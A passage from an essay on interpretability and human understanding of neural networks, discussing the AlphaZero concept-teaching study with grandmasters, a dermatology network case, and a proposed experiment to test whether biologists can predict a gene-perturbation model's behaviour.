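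Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer of AlphaZero's network computes for each position. To find one, a program compares the line of play AlphaZero chose with a worse line it rejected, and searches for a direction along which the chosen positions score higher. The researchers discarded most candidates, keeping only concepts that were teachable and new. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training a weaker network on example positions and checking whether it improved. A concept counted as new if human games did not already express it well.

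Finally, they tested whether four grandmasters could learn the remaining concepts. A chess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations in those positions, and then tried to solve new positions that illustrated the same concept. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions.

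This is impressive, since players this good have little left to learn from ordinary lessons. But with only four players, all of them would improve one time in 16 even if each were as likely to get worse as to get better. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of positions without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain could have come from warming up or from an easier second set. A grandmaster might also have learned only that the answers in this study tend to be surprising. A second comparison group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would have shown whether the particular concept mattered.

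The grandmasters learned to find moves, but nobody tested whether they could explain why the moves work. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, would still count this as practical understanding, which he identifies with skills that people acquire through effort and can control. His example is a radiologist who has learned to see tumours in X-rays but may not be able to explain how. On that view, a biologist who has learned to recognise a cell state from a network's features also has practical understanding, but does not yet understand how the state arises.

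It is less clear how much of this result carries over to nature. The rules of chess are complete and known, and AlphaZero trained on the game itself, so a concept that helps it win is true of chess. A network trained on RNA counts is trained only on measurements, and an idea that helps it predict them may reflect the laboratory's chemistry rather than the cell's biology. The grandmasters could also check a surprising move by playing it out in their heads, which nobody can do with a cell. Even in chess, the concepts that people can learn may be a small share of what a network uses. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that the early layers of a grandmaster-level network encoded human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's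 strength, the figure was 50 to 65 per cent.

In a smaller but similar case from medicine, Philipp Tschandl and colleagues noticed in 2020 that a network classifying skin lesions gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it identified pigmented actinic keratoses, which are rough patches. They taught medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and the share of these patches that the students diagnosed correctly rose from about a third to nearly half. Dermatologists already knew that sun damage causes the patches, but the students had been neglecting this fact. They therefore learned something about the disease and not just about the network.

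### A way to measure intelligibility

These studies all measure something close to intelligibility, such as how well people find groups, match displays or solve positions. De Regt's criterion suggests a more direct test, which is to give people a representation and see whether they can predict the model's qualitative behaviour in new cases without running it.

For a model of gene perturbations, the researchers would recruit biologists and randomly assign them to two groups. One group would study the representation, such as a network diagram or a set of labelled features. The other would spend the same time on ordinary background reading, to show how much the biologists could predict from their training alone. Both groups would then answer questions, without a computer, about perturbations neither had seen, such as whether silencing gene A raises gene B, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

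The questions need to be balanced so that each of the three answers is correct equally often. In the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, silencing a gene significantly changed only a few dozen of the thousands of genes measured, so someone who always answered "unchanged" would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. On balanced questions, that strategy would score 33 per cent. If each biologist answers 40 such questions and scores typically vary by 15 points between people, about 16 biologists in each group would usually be enough to detect a 15-point difference. The researchers could also ask the biologists to rate their understanding before and after the test. If a representation raised the ratings given before the test but not the test scores, it would be producing the illusion that Messeri and Crockett describe.

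The researchers should mark the same answers twice, once against the model's predictions and once against laboratory measurements. Suppose the background readers get 45 per cent right on both markings, while the group given the representation gets 60 per cent right against the model and 47 per cent against the measurements. The representation has then closed about a quarter of the gap between the background readers' score and a perfect score in predicting the model, but almost none of that gap in predicting the cell. The biologists who used it are better at predicting what the model will do, but they would be wrong to rely on the model when choosing a drug target.
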